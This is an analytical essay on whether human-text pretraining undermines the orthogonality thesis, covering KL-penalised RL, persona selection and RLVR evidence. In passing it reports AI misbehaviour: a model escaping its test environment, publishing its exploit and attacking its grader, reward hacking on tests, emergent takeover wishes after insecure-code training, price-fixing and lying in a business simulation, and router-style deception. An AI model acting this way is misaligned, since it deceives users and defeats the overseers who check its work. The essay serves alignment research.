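# Does the human-text objection to the orthogonality thesis depend on how AI is trained today?

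## The orthogonality thesis and the objection from human text

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go together with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will*, and it has figured in arguments about dangerous AI ever since. If it is true, nobody can assume that a machine will be kind merely because it is very intelligent.

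People often reply that the thesis is true but doesn't matter much in practice. They point out that today's leading AI systems are language models, which learn by predicting huge quantities of human writing, and they expect such systems to pick up human-like goals along with grammar and general knowledge. This expectation depends on current training methods, which developers are already changing.

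### What Bostrom claimed

Bostrom described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Orthogonal axes are perpendicular, so a point can move along one without moving along the other. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, whether or not the ends are worth having. A machine that planned superbly would be intelligent in this sense even if its only goal were to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or, in the stock example, to make as many paperclips as possible.

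This narrow sense of intelligence matters because a critic may feel that any really intelligent being would notice that counting sand is pointless. Bostrom answers with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is wholly indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be an excellent planner, and the thesis concerns only skill at planning. He treats morality the same way. Even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully grasps them, an agent could plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

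He allows a few exceptions, which do little to weaken the main idea. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that can rewrite itself and strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

### Possible and likely

All of this concerns what could exist. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis implies that most combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible, but not that it would be easy to give a superintelligent machine a chosen goal. This is the possibility reading of the thesis. To refute it, a critic would have to show that some large class of combinations cannot exist.

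The likelihood reading is the stronger claim that the AI systems people build are likely to have goals foreign to human ones. It needs evidence about which methods developers use and what those methods tend to produce, because showing that such systems are possible doesn't show that they are likely.

The two readings are easy to confuse, partly because Bostrom's paper contains both. He writes that a machine with a simple goal, such as calculating the decimals of pi, is "probably technically easier" to build than one with human-like values. That is a claim about likelihood, and he gives almost no argument for it. It was a reasonable guess in 2012 if one imagined a programmer having to write the goal down, since calculating pi is much easier to specify than kindness. But it depends on an assumption about how machines get their goals, and the orthogonality thesis includes no such assumption.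 Another argument for the likelihood reading is that very few of the possible goals are friendly to people. Whether training resembles a random draw from those possible goals is a separate dispute.

Bostrom also allowed for the objection from human text, years before anyone had a reason to make it. He lists three ways to predict what a superintelligent machine would want. One is to trust the competence of its designers, and another is to reason about the subgoals, such as staying in existence and gathering resources, that would serve almost any final goal. He calls the remaining way inheritance. If engineers made a digital mind directly from a human template, for instance by copying a brain in detail, it might keep the original's motives even after they made it far more intelligent. The objection from human text is that language models are a case of inheritance, with writing in place of the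 brain scan. Bostrom warned that the copying or later enhancement could easily corrupt the goals, and this warning applies to language models too.

### How human writing becomes a prior

Developers make a language model in two phases. In the first, pretraining, they train a neural network on a very large body of text to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token, so a confident wrong guess gets a large penalty. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. A program generates text with the model by drawing a token from the predicted probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating.

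Post-training is everything that developers do after pretraining to shape how the model acts, usually so that it behaves as a helpful assistant. Much of it is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries something, receives a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. The reward may reflect what human raters prefer. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Pretraining pushes a network towards what people wrote, while RL pushes it towards whatever scores well, even if people never wrote anything like it.

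A persona is a character, with traits and goals, that a language model can simulate. One observer quoted in TIME (2026) includes fictional, mythical and non-human roles among these characters. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, regards the assistant that users talk to as one such character.

"Prior" is a word from Bayesian statistics. It means how probable something is before a given piece of evidence comes in, and the rule for combining the two is short:

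odds after the evidence = prior odds × how much better one hypothesis predicts the evidence than the other

Suppose post-training might bring out either of two characters. One means well, and the other secretly wants paperclips and behaves well for tactical reasons. Suppose also that human writing makes the well-meaning one 1,000 times likelier at the start. If post-training rewards only conduct that both characters would show, the odds stay at 1,000 to 1, and the outcome depends on the prior from human writing. But if later training favors the paperclip character by a factor of two, ten times over, the odds shift by a factor of 1,024 and the advantage is gone. These numbers are invented, and training a network is not literally this calculation, but the example shows why so many people find the objection attractive and how it could fail.

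The human-text prior is the set of tendencies a model acquires by learning to predict human writing, which make some behaviors and goals much more likely than others before further training. Researchers usually use KL divergence to measure how far later training has moved a model's outputs from this starting point. For a new distribution P and an old one Q, it is the sum, over all outputs x, of P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x)). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and large when the new model often produces outputs that the old one almost never would.

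### The objection, step by step

The fullest recent version of the argument is the Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?*, an essay that Harry Law published in April 2026. Laid out in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. Developers begin today's leading AI systems by training a network to predict human text.
2. Human text is full of norms. A promise binds the person who makes it, an accusation calls for an answer, and an excuse admits that there was a standard to meet. A network cannot predict such text well without learning these relations.
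3. So the outputs that a pretrained model is most likely to produce already lean towards human ways of judging and acting. Law calls this lean a "normative prior".
4. Post-training selects among tendencies that are already present. It does not write goals onto a blank slate.
5. The finished system will therefore probably have broadly human-like goals, and the reasonable default expectation is "partial alignment".
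6. The orthogonality thesis is true in the abstract and misleading about the systems that people are building.

The conclusion does not count against the possibility reading. Law says outright that the thesis is correct in its most abstract form, and that the ability to solve hard problems does not logically entail sharing human values. He objects to the expectation that AI will be misaligned unless someone first solves an exceptionally hard problem. He does not always distinguish this expectation from the possibility reading. At one point he writes that orthogonality should predict that a model could learn what words mean without learning the norms for using them, but only the likelihood reading could predict anything about what a model will learn from a given body of text.

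The claim that models learn human norms is the best supported part of the argument. Law cites a March 2026 study that compared base models with their post-trained versions on thousands of human decisions in strategic games. The base models predicted people's choices better by nearly ten to one in games of many rounds, where people retaliate and return favors, though the post-trained models did better in one-shot games. This is good evidence that pretraining captures how people behave, but much weaker evidence about what a finished system will pursue, because a model can predict human revenge very well without being vengeful itself.

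The claim that post-training only selects from a model's pretrained repertoire is shakier. In its favor, Law points out that a small amount of hostile fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, and that models tend to drift back towards their pretrained behavior when later training signals stop or conflict. He reads this as a sign of how deep pretraining goes, and he may well be right. But it also means that the layer selecting decent behavior is thin, and he concedes that it is easy to remove. The repertoire also includes behavior that is not decent, because models, in Law's phrase, "inherit all of us".

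Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, defends a bolder version of the objection, in which orthogonality does not apply to language models. He argues that a model given the unfinished sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly complete it with a condemnation, because writers mostly do, and concludes that language models give ethical answers by default. The example does not establish this, because crime fiction and propaganda are also human text. Law, who also defends the objection, accepts that a base model will produce unsafe text with very little steering.

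Heylighen's other argument does target the possibility reading. He says an agent with a single goal and no other values would have to search through every course of action. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words already allows 10^2000 candidates, more than any physical computer could examine. On his account, a mind needs values to pick out the few options that deserve attention. But an agent can learn which options look promising without learning that murder is wrong. Heylighen's illustration is chess, which has some 4 × 10^88 possible sequences of moves, and chess programs beat every human player while pursuing only a win. He would answer that such shortcuts work only in narrow domains, and general ones have so far proved hard to find. His argument shows that intelligence needs some sense of relevance, but not that this sense has to be human.

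### Representing a goal and adopting it

An account of language models that spread among alignment researchers in 2022 treats a base model as a simulator, which is in tension with the whole objection. It compares the network to the laws of physics, which apply to everyone regardless of their morals. The network supplies a rule for how text continues, and that rule produces the characters in the text. Given a poisoner's diary, for example, the network will continue with the poisoner's next purchase. Pretraining scores the network only on its predictions, not on their effects in the world, so it doesn't reward the network for advancing any character's plans.

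On this account, a good enough text predictor can simulate agents with any goal and any degree of skill up to the limit of its own ability. Bostrom's thesis then applies to the simulated agents, because how well the network predicts doesn't restrict what goals they can have.

Law grants that an actor who plays saints and villains equally well is not a saint, but argues that a simulator that has absorbed the whole range of human judgment has the structure that makes post-training work. This explains why developers might find it easy to bring out a good character, but leaves open whether anything in the model resists a bad one. Elsewhere Law suggests that a system whose skill consists in using human norms may be unable to be indifferent to them. Con men are the obvious counterexample, since they use their understanding of honesty to deceive people. A network that can write a convincing fraudulent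 letter has also learned a great deal about honesty, and it uses that knowledge to deceive the reader.

The simulator account does not refute the objection, though, because a system can represent a goal without being likely to adopt it, just as a crime novelist can describe a murderer's aims in detail without being likely to share them. An AI system adopts a goal when that goal guides what it does across many situations, including ones where no prompt asked for it. A prompt can call up almost any character, but without such a prompt, common human characters may still turn up far more often than strange ones. The objection needs only this second claim, together with a post-training process that does not work against it. A reader commenting on *Orthogonality is expensive*, a blog post about why general-purpose goal-seekers take so many resources to build, holds an intermediate position. The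 commenter says that large pretrained models are good at pursuing any goal that is plausible given their training text, which means roughly any goal a person might have, and that this is most true before anyone applies RL that rewards outcomes.

Human text also includes characters with strange goals, some of them there because people worried about them. Heylighen says there is zero chance that a language model would propose feeding people into a paperclip factory, unless it has been trained on the commentaries on Bostrom. Language models have all been trained on those commentaries. In a passage that a reader quotes beneath the Cosmos Institute essay, Anthropic reports that assistants early in post-training sometimes express a wish to take over the world to make paperclips.

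The prior also depends on which text a model is trained on. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on varying amounts of writing about AI behaving well or badly. More documents about misaligned AI produced notably more misaligned behavior. Later training could misalign a model just by making a character that is rare in the pretrained model common, without inventing an alien goal.

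### Where the premise runs out

Almost any misconduct has some human precedent, which makes the objection hard to test against the behavior of present models. Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model from April 2026, broke out of a restricted environment during testing and posted the details of its exploit on obscure public websites. On another occasion, it attacked the model grading its work. Law compares this behavior to a desperate professional cutting corners. He may be right, but he could probably describe almost any misdeed in similar terms.

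He sees the danger and names two findings that would count against his view. The first would be that base models show no particular tendency towards human behavior, however the prompt frames the situation. The second would be that post-training can align an agent trained without any human language, demonstrations or reward signals as readily as it aligns a language model. In that case, human text would be contributing little.

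The second test is hard to run because someone would first have to define "as readily" for an agent that cannot read an instruction, but its logic is still useful. If Law is right, the agent without human data should be the harder one to align, because it lacks what makes language models easy to align. So the stronger the objection is for language models, the less reassurance it offers about systems that learned in some other way.

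The objection has a premise about training data, so its conclusion covers only systems for which that premise holds. Law restricts his claim to systems made by "autoregressive language modelling over human-generated text", in which a model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. He does not promise that future systems will be made this way, and writes near the end, "I don't know whether this state of affairs will hold." A reader replied that many stories about deceptive AI already assume a kind of training in which the pretraining prior matters much less. The two sides disagree more about future systems than about current ones. *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay from the pessimistic side, grants that Claude's apparent niceness is some evidence for optimism about current language models, but argues that future AI will be unlike them.

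The objection gives no reason to expect human-like goals in a system trained without human text, but it does not follow that the system's goals will be alien. That claim would be the likelihood reading again, and it would need its own support from facts about the rewards, the environment and the designers' choices.

The premise can also be only partly true. A system may start from human text and then get so much other training that little of the prior is left, or it may learn from human text only indirectly. Four changes in training could have these effects. Heavier reinforcement learning (RL) keeps the pretrained starting point but adds pressure from rewards that may have nothing to do with how people behave. In self-play, a system learns from tasks it sets itself or from games against copies of itself, and it can start with or without a pretrained language model. Synthetic data, produced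 by a model or a program, can replace human writing in pretraining, so that human writing influences the system only through whatever produced the data. Developers can also build agents around a world model, a learned component that predicts what will happen next, including the results of possible actions. Human text might then inform the agent's predictions without influencing its objective. RL from scratch goes further than all four, since it starts from a randomly initialized network and uses no human text or demonstrations. In that case the premise is false, and people influence the agent's goals only through the rewards and environment they choose for it.

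## How pretraining on human text limits the goals a model acquires

Reinforcement learning (RL) starts with the pretrained network and changes it gradually. Human text might still influence the model's goals after those changes, for three reasons. RL can reward only what the model does, and at first the model does what human text made likely. Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the pretrained model. Pretraining also gives the model many characters it can imitate, and these may be easier to adapt than to replace.

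### The starting point

The grader can score a behavior only if it appears among the model's answers. If the pretrained model does something once in a thousand attempts, ten thousand attempts will contain about ten examples for training to reinforce. If it does so once in 10^50 attempts, no developer will ever see an example, so training can't reinforce the behavior, however much reward it would have earned.

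The prior from pretraining keeps a model from acquiring some strange goals because the model almost never acts on them. An agent devoted to paperclips might score very well on some task, but a model that doesn't act like one won't receive that reward.

This protection weakens during training, because each round samples answers from the model the previous round produced. Suppose a behavior consists of three unusual steps, each with an independent chance of one in a thousand, so the full sequence has a chance of one in a billion. If the grader rewards only the full sequence, the model will probably never produce it. If the grader rewards each step separately, training can make the first step common, then the second, until the model can easily produce the full sequence. The protection therefore depends a lot on whether a series of small changes, each rewarded, leads from human-like behavior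 to the strange behavior.

### The KL penalty

Many developers also hold the model near its starting point on purpose. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of texts, a second network learns to predict which text they prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. Developers usually subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence between the new model and the old one. Training then tries to maximize

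average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π0)

Here π0 is the pretrained model, π is the model in training, and β is a positive number that the developers choose. When β is large, it takes a lot of extra reward to offset the penalty for moving a given distance from π0.

This problem has an exact solution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible model is

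π*(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

In this formula, x is the prompt and y is a response. π0(y|x) is the probability that the pretrained model gives that response, r(x,y) is the reward for that response, and π*(y|x) is the response's probability under the best model. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side by a constant Z, its sum over all possible responses, gives the actual probabilities.

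*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a version of this proof. The KL divergence between π and π0 is the average of log π − log π0 over the new model's responses, so dividing the objective by β gives the average of r/β + log π0 − log π. By the formula for π*, the first two terms equal log π* + log Z. The divided objective is therefore log Z minus the KL divergence between π and π*. Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when π = π*.

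Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes's rule. The pretrained model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the trained model is the result of combining them. To see what this means for two particular responses, a and b, divide the formula for one by the formula for the other. Z cancels, and taking logarithms gives

log [π*(a|x) / π*(b|x)] = log [π0(a|x) / π0(b|x)] + [r(x,a) − r(x,b)] / β

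Training changes the log-odds of one response over another by the difference in their rewards divided by β. The same is true of two kinds of behavior, such as honest and dishonest answers, as long as all responses within each kind earn the same reward.

Suppose a pretrained model is 1,000 times likelier to admit ignorance than to invent an answer, and a grader fooled by the invention gives it one more point. With β = 1, the reward shifts the odds by a factor of e, about 2.7, so admitting ignorance is still likelier by 368 to 1. With the same human-text prior and the same reward but β = 0.1, the odds shift by a factor of about 22,000, and invention becomes likelier by 22 to 1. Invention overtakes admitting ignorance when β falls below roughly 0.145.

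As β shrinks, smaller differences in reward are enough to override the prior. With no penalty, the optimum no longer depends on the prior. Korbak and colleagues show that the best model under plain RL puts all its probability on whatever scores highest, even if that is a single sequence of words. They call this distribution collapse and cite cases in translation, summarization and story generation where models trained for reward lost fluency and variety. Neither better exploration nor a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would prevent it, because keeping lower-scoring outputs never increases expected reward.

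### When rewards tie

The prior has much more influence when two behaviors earn exactly the same reward. The last term of the equation is then zero, so the original odds stay the same for any β above zero. Ties are common in RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), because each answer either passes or fails. As β approaches zero, the best model becomes the pretrained model restricted to answers that pass. Korbak and colleagues discuss a similar rule, a ban on curse words, under which permitted sentences keep their old probabilities relative to one another.

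Suppose that a coding model can pass a set of tests either by solving the problem or by writing a program that recognizes the tests. If every attempt of both kinds passes, training doesn't change the ratio between them. But honest solutions to hard problems often fail. If only a fifth of them pass while every shortcut does, keeping only the passing answers multiplies the odds of a shortcut over an honest solution by five. One round of this would leave a strong prior intact. But if this shift carries over to new problems of the same difficulty, and developers use the resulting model as the new reference point each time, five rounds multiply the odds by 3,125.

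The KL penalty also can't distinguish between some goals, because it only compares responses to the prompts that come up in training. Two characters who answer all of those prompts identically have a divergence of zero, even if one would behave terribly in a situation that training never included. The reward can't separate them either, so their relative odds still depend on the prior. This is reassuring if human text strongly favors the decent character.

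All this describes an ideal endpoint, which real training runs may not reach. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account doesn't explain why reward in RLHF rises roughly with the square root of KL divergence. Many runs also have no explicit KL penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that this often matters less than it seems, because developers who stop training once the model has moved a certain distance are limiting KL divergence anyway. Proximal policy optimization, a common RL algorithm, also limits how far the model moves in each step. However, the model can still move far over many steps, and early stopping protects the prior only as long as developers choose to do it.

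### Most of the skill, little of the choice

Steven Byrnes uses a made-up example in *Foom & Doom 2* to show how much of a model's ability comes from pretraining. A randomly initialized network asked for a difficult mathematical proof would produce a correct one with probability 10^-50. Pretraining raises the probability to 0.1%, RLHF or a similar method raises it to 1%, and RLVR raises it to 30%.

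These stages can be compared in bits, where one bit is a doubling of probability. In this example, pretraining multiplies the probability by 10^47, or about 156 bits, and all the later training multiplies it by 300, or a little over 8 bits. Pretraining therefore supplies about 95% of the total bits. Byrnes, whose own rule of thumb is 99%, concludes that post-training mostly favors some pretrained patterns of behavior over others. He adds that RLHF uses far less computing power than pretraining. RLVR uses more, but as he understood it in June 2025, most of that went to generating attempts and relatively little to changing the network.

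Even if 95% of a model's skill comes from human text, that does not mean its goals are about 95% human. A persona with prior odds of 1 to 300 needs only about eight bits, a factor of 300, to reach even odds. Under the formula, this requires a reward advantage of 5.7 × β, or a little over half a point when β = 0.1.

Most of the 156 bits specify knowledge that every plausible character needs. To produce a correct proof, a model has to know English, algebra and what counts as a proof, whether its character is a fraud or an honest mathematician. Once a network has that knowledge, choosing between the two characters takes very little further information. Even picking one character from 300 equally likely ones takes just over 8 bits. Later training could therefore still determine a model's goals even if a large share of its capability comes from pretraining.

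RL that makes correct proofs 300 times more likely does not necessarily make any particular persona 300 times more likely. If a ruthless character and a kind one are equally good at proofs, rewarding proofs does not change their relative odds. The dispute is over what else a reward for competence selects for.

Byrnes thinks RLVR selects for ruthlessness. He divides a pretrained model's behavior into lasting niceness, niceness that would turn into betrayal given the opportunity, and a mixture of grumpy and incoherent behavior. RLHF removes most of the mixture. Human raters can't tell the two kinds of niceness apart, so RLHF rewards both equally. Both grow, and their ratio stays where human text set it, which he considers favorable. RLVR then rewards success by any means, which he thinks shifts the ratio toward the treacherous kind as the model becomes more competent. Fixing buggy training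 environments, where models could succeed by lying and cheating, should reduce the shift for a given gain in competence, but he doesn't know whether it can be eliminated.

The RLHF half of this argument follows from the equation if raters can't tell the two kinds apart. For the RLVR half, he relies partly on a general theory of how goal-seekers treat other people and partly on users' reports that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more than older ones. Those reports are weak evidence of a change in goals, since a model could learn to game tests without learning to betray anyone. Measurements of RL's effects on real models are better evidence.

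### Characters that post-training reuses

The formula treats responses as separate items, each with its own reward. But a network doesn't store responses separately, so training it on one changes many others. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written for Anthropic, offers an account of which others will change. It claims that post-training brings out and refines one of the many personas a model learned in pretraining, the Assistant, and that this persona's traits then explain much of what the system does.

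The account predicts that when training reinforces a response to a prompt, the Assistant becomes more like the sort of character who would respond that way. For instance, researchers have found that a model trained to slip insecure code into its answers to simple programming requests may go on to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. A person who secretly sabotages someone's software is probably not nice in other ways, which would explain why the training also affects behavior that seems unrelated to code.

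A follow-up experiment supports this explanation. Researchers trained models on the same insecure code but changed the prompts so that the user explicitly asked for it, and the broad misbehavior did not appear. A model that writes bad code on request is only following instructions. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who plays a bully in the school play and learns from the applause to be an actor rather than a bully. It would be hard to explain why the wording of the request matters so much if training only strengthened particular strings of code.

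Researchers have also found evidence inside the networks using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into "features" that each tend to be active when some recognizable concept is present. Marks and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on a pretrained model typically still work well on the post-trained version, which suggests that the two share most of their concepts. Wang and colleagues (2025) examined versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, and found a feature they named "toxic persona". Turning it up strengthened the misaligned behavior, and turning it down weakened it. The same feature was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in its pretraining text, so the later training had apparently reactivated a persona learned in pretraining rather than created a new one.

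Lu and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for the ordinary, well-behaved Assistant. They identified a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how Assistant-like the model is. Pushing the activity the opposite way made models respond as if they were not AI assistants. The direction already existed in the pretrained versions of these models, where it appeared to represent helpful, professional human characters.

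This evidence probably overstates the case somewhat, as Marks and colleagues admit. Features a network learns from human text may be easier for people to interpret than features it develops during RL. If so, researchers will mostly find the familiar ones. One study found that new features made up less than 1% of the total, and many of them related to things like refusing requests, but the number of features is weak evidence of their importance.

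If the persona account is right, it supports the human-text objection's prediction that AI will have human-like goals much better than its prediction that those goals will be good. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behavior to come from recognizable human traits such as ambition, megalomania, paranoia and resentment. When testers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to maximize profits in a simulated business, it misbehaved in ways familiar from human business, colluding with other sellers to fix prices and lying in negotiations.

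### Agency outside the persona

None of this evidence rules out that something in the network other than the Assistant also steers its behavior. Marks and colleagues don't claim to know whether the Assistant is the only source of goal-directed behavior, and they describe a range of views.

The "shoggoth" view, named after a monster from horror fiction, is that the network has goals of its own, possibly incomprehensible ones, and plays the Assistant only because doing so serves them. The "operating system" view is the opposite extreme. It extends the simulator account to post-trained models, so that all the agency still belongs to the simulated characters. If this second view were right, the objection from human text would be much stronger, because every goal in the system would belong to some persona.

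The "router" view falls between these two. It is less dramatic than the shoggoth view and perhaps more worrying in practice. On this view, post-training builds a small mechanism that chooses which persona to use. Marks and colleagues illustrate it with two imaginary personas, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could simulate Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob truthfully says he doesn't know and Alice never gets the question, so the system deceives its users even though neither persona lies.

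A router could pursue a goal in the same way. If developers reward a model for keeping users engaged, it might learn to switch to whichever persona holds a particular user's attention, without any of them caring about engagement. Marks and colleagues think such a mechanism would be crude compared with the personas, and that its "goal" would be easy to predict from the training. Still, although everything the user read would sound human, the goal would come from the reward and not from human text.

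The available tests don't settle which view is right. In one, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promised to flip a coin, then ask for help with a pleasant probability problem if it landed heads or with poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. The model had to continue the user's message from the point where the coin had just landed. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many variations of the test, the pretrained version typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

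So post-training had affected text outside the Assistant's part of the conversation, and a post-trained model is not just predicting human writing. On the shoggoth view, this is because the network itself has acquired preferences, while on the operating-system view, it is because the Assistant's traits have spread to the other voices. Another observation counts against strong versions of the shoggoth view. When asked for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file. We might expect an agent with its own agenda to show some sign of it there, but Marks and colleagues typically see none.

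### Why larger post-training might weaken the effect

RL can produce agency without personas, since randomly initialized networks have learned to play superhuman chess without any human games. Marks and colleagues give two reasons to think that post-trained language models are different. First, post-training may teach little and mainly draw out abilities the model already has. Second, adapting an existing persona is a simple way to score well, because developers mostly reward things that a helpful and knowledgeable person might say, and the network can already simulate such people. Marks and colleagues compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers instead of starting again for each animal.

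The evidence on the first reason is mixed. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data, which is what we would expect if post-training mostly draws out existing abilities. Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small pretrained models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to learn the skill from scratch. If post-training can teach new abilities, doing much more of it creates more opportunities to build agency that doesn't come from a persona. Marks and colleagues accept this, and expect models to become less like their pretrained versions as post-training increases.

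They are less sure about the second reason. Adapting a persona stops being the easy option only when no persona fits the task well. Their examples are systems that work with industrial sensors or genomic data, or that directly run physical equipment in hundreds of factories at once. However, each generation of AI assistants leaves traces in the text that the next generation learns from, so later models may soon have a well-developed "AI assistant" character to reuse, whether or not it resembles a human.

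Post-training grew a great deal during 2025, and Marks and colleagues did not feel that their account became any worse at predicting what assistants do. Their impression is useful evidence because they work closely with the models, but it is not a measurement and covers only one year. They find it plausible that the account will stay useful, and also that it will become much less so.

One of them, Lindsey (2026), wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of persona selection, which predicts that a change to a character's traits will appear wherever the character does. Perhaps different contexts elicit somewhat different characters, or perhaps the training taught habits specific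 to certain contexts and the older tendencies still determine behavior elsewhere. The second explanation would mean that the human-text prior is very persistent, but also that developers' corrections to its bad parts would not spread to other contexts.

Some alignment training does carry over to new situations. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that training Claude on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, and on fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably, improved its behavior on tests that looked nothing like those texts. Demonstrations of good behavior were often not enough by themselves, and teaching the model to explain why some actions are better than others worked better. This fits the persona account quite well, since a reader learns more about someone from a description of their character than from a few examples of their conduct. It also means that human text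 does not guarantee which character post-training brings out, because that depends on how developers do the training.

Lindsey points out that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Marks and colleagues were already unsure whether a model treats its written reasoning as the Assistant's thoughts or only as a calculation that helps produce the Assistant's answer. As models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, a human-sounding answer becomes weaker evidence that a human-like persona did the thinking.

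### Conditions for the constraint

Human text limits a model's goals only if the network learned from human text before it learned from rewards. A KL penalty cannot make up for a different starting point, because it keeps the model close to whatever reference model the developers choose. The penalty preserves nothing human if the reference is a random network, and it also preserves the effects of earlier RL if the reference has already been through a lot of it.

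The selection pressure on goals also has to be small compared with the prior odds. The amount of RL is a poor measure of this pressure. A long run in which honest and dishonest characters score equally well may leave the odds between them roughly unchanged, while a short run that strongly rewards dishonesty can reverse them. To judge a particular run, one would want to know how large the differences in reward are, how strongly the penalty counteracts them, and how often the developers have moved the reference point.

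Finally, the tasks have to be ones that a human-like persona can do. Human writing describes many people who write software, negotiate contracts or prove theorems, so a network can earn high rewards in those jobs by adapting a persona it learned from that writing. But no one described there adjusts the valves of several hundred factories every few milliseconds from raw sensor readings. A network trained for that job might still use a persona to talk to the engineers, but the part that runs the valves would get its objective from the reward.

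## What large-scale reinforcement learning has changed in pretrained models

Developers train pretrained models with much more reinforcement learning (RL) than they did a few years ago. These models still begin with human text, so heavier RL only partly departs from the conditions that the human-text objection assumes. Researchers can study this change in leading models today. RL seems to supply a tiny share of what a model knows, but there is now fairly good evidence that it can change a model's motives.

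### How little RL teaches per unit of compute

A network that learns to predict text gets a correction at every token. If it gave the actual next token a probability of one in eight, that token carries three bits of new information, and a thousand tokens like it carry 3,000 bits. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model might write a thousand tokens and then get only a pass or a fail. That result carries at most one bit on average, when the model passes half the time. If the model passes once in a thousand attempts, the average falls to about 0.011 bits, because nearly every result is a predictable failure. RL also takes more computing time per token, since the model writes its attempts one token at a time, while in pretraining it can process a whole document at once.

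Steven Byrnes relied on this difference in July 2026, when he argued that language models still get their abilities mostly from imitation. He estimated that if RLVR takes up half of a model's training compute, it might supply only 0.01% of the information. The same amount of compute would then provide about 10,000 times as much information in pretraining as in RLVR, and RLVR would need 99.99% of the compute to supply half of the information.

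Public figures for RL's share of compute are poor. Byrnes vaguely remembered hearing that it was more than half, then changed his guess to 20% after a reader reported an AI model's estimate, based on public models and hints about private ones. This is weak evidence, but the exact number matters little here because, at Byrnes's ratio, a 20% share of compute would supply about 0.0025% of the information.

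One reader attributed companies' heavy spending on RL, despite its inefficiency, to diminishing returns from pretraining. Ten times more pretraining compute removes only about 11% of the prediction error that further training could still remove, so moving some compute from pretraining to RL increases that error only slightly. RL also teaches the skills that companies want to sell, such as finishing a coding task, whereas much of what a network learns in pretraining is unrelated to those skills.

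Byrnes thought RLVR's share of the changes to the network would be about as small as its share of the information. Another reader doubted this. When an attempt succeeds, training raises the probability of every token in it, much as if the attempt were a page of pretraining text, so one bit of feedback can change a lot of the network. But the model wrote the attempt itself, so less of it is new to the model than a page by someone else would be. The same reader suspects that some of what companies call RL includes a lot of human help. For example, a person might give the model hints until it solves a problem, and the company might then train on the solution with the hints removed. If so, some human influence also enters during the RL phase.

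One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that even if the 0.01% figure is right, we can infer little from it about a model's goals, because a goal takes up so few bits compared with the facts a model learns. If pretraining conveys ten trillion bits, 0.01% of that is a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, which is far more than anyone would need to write down a goal.

Byrnes accepted much of this but answered that pretraining supplies goals as well as facts. A base model may continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, and once developers give it tools, that prediction can become an action. He also said he doesn't know how to calculate from first principles how fast RL dilutes a model's niceness, so we have to look at evidence from actual models.

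### New abilities or more reliable ones

If RL only makes a model do more often what it could already do, everything the finished model does has a source in pretraining, as the human-text objection assumes.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a 2% success rate per attempt becomes a 99% chance over 256 attempts.

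The mathematics tests compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to versions trained with RLVR. The RLVR versions did better with one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on all the benchmarks. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts.

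Lucky guesses could explain this, because the grader checks only the final answer. Yue and colleagues therefore took the hardest problems the models had solved in one benchmark, those with a success rate below 5%, and read the reasoning behind the correct answers. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the RLVR version had one for 23 of its 25. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing all the tests, but the models they started from in those experiments had already had some post-training.

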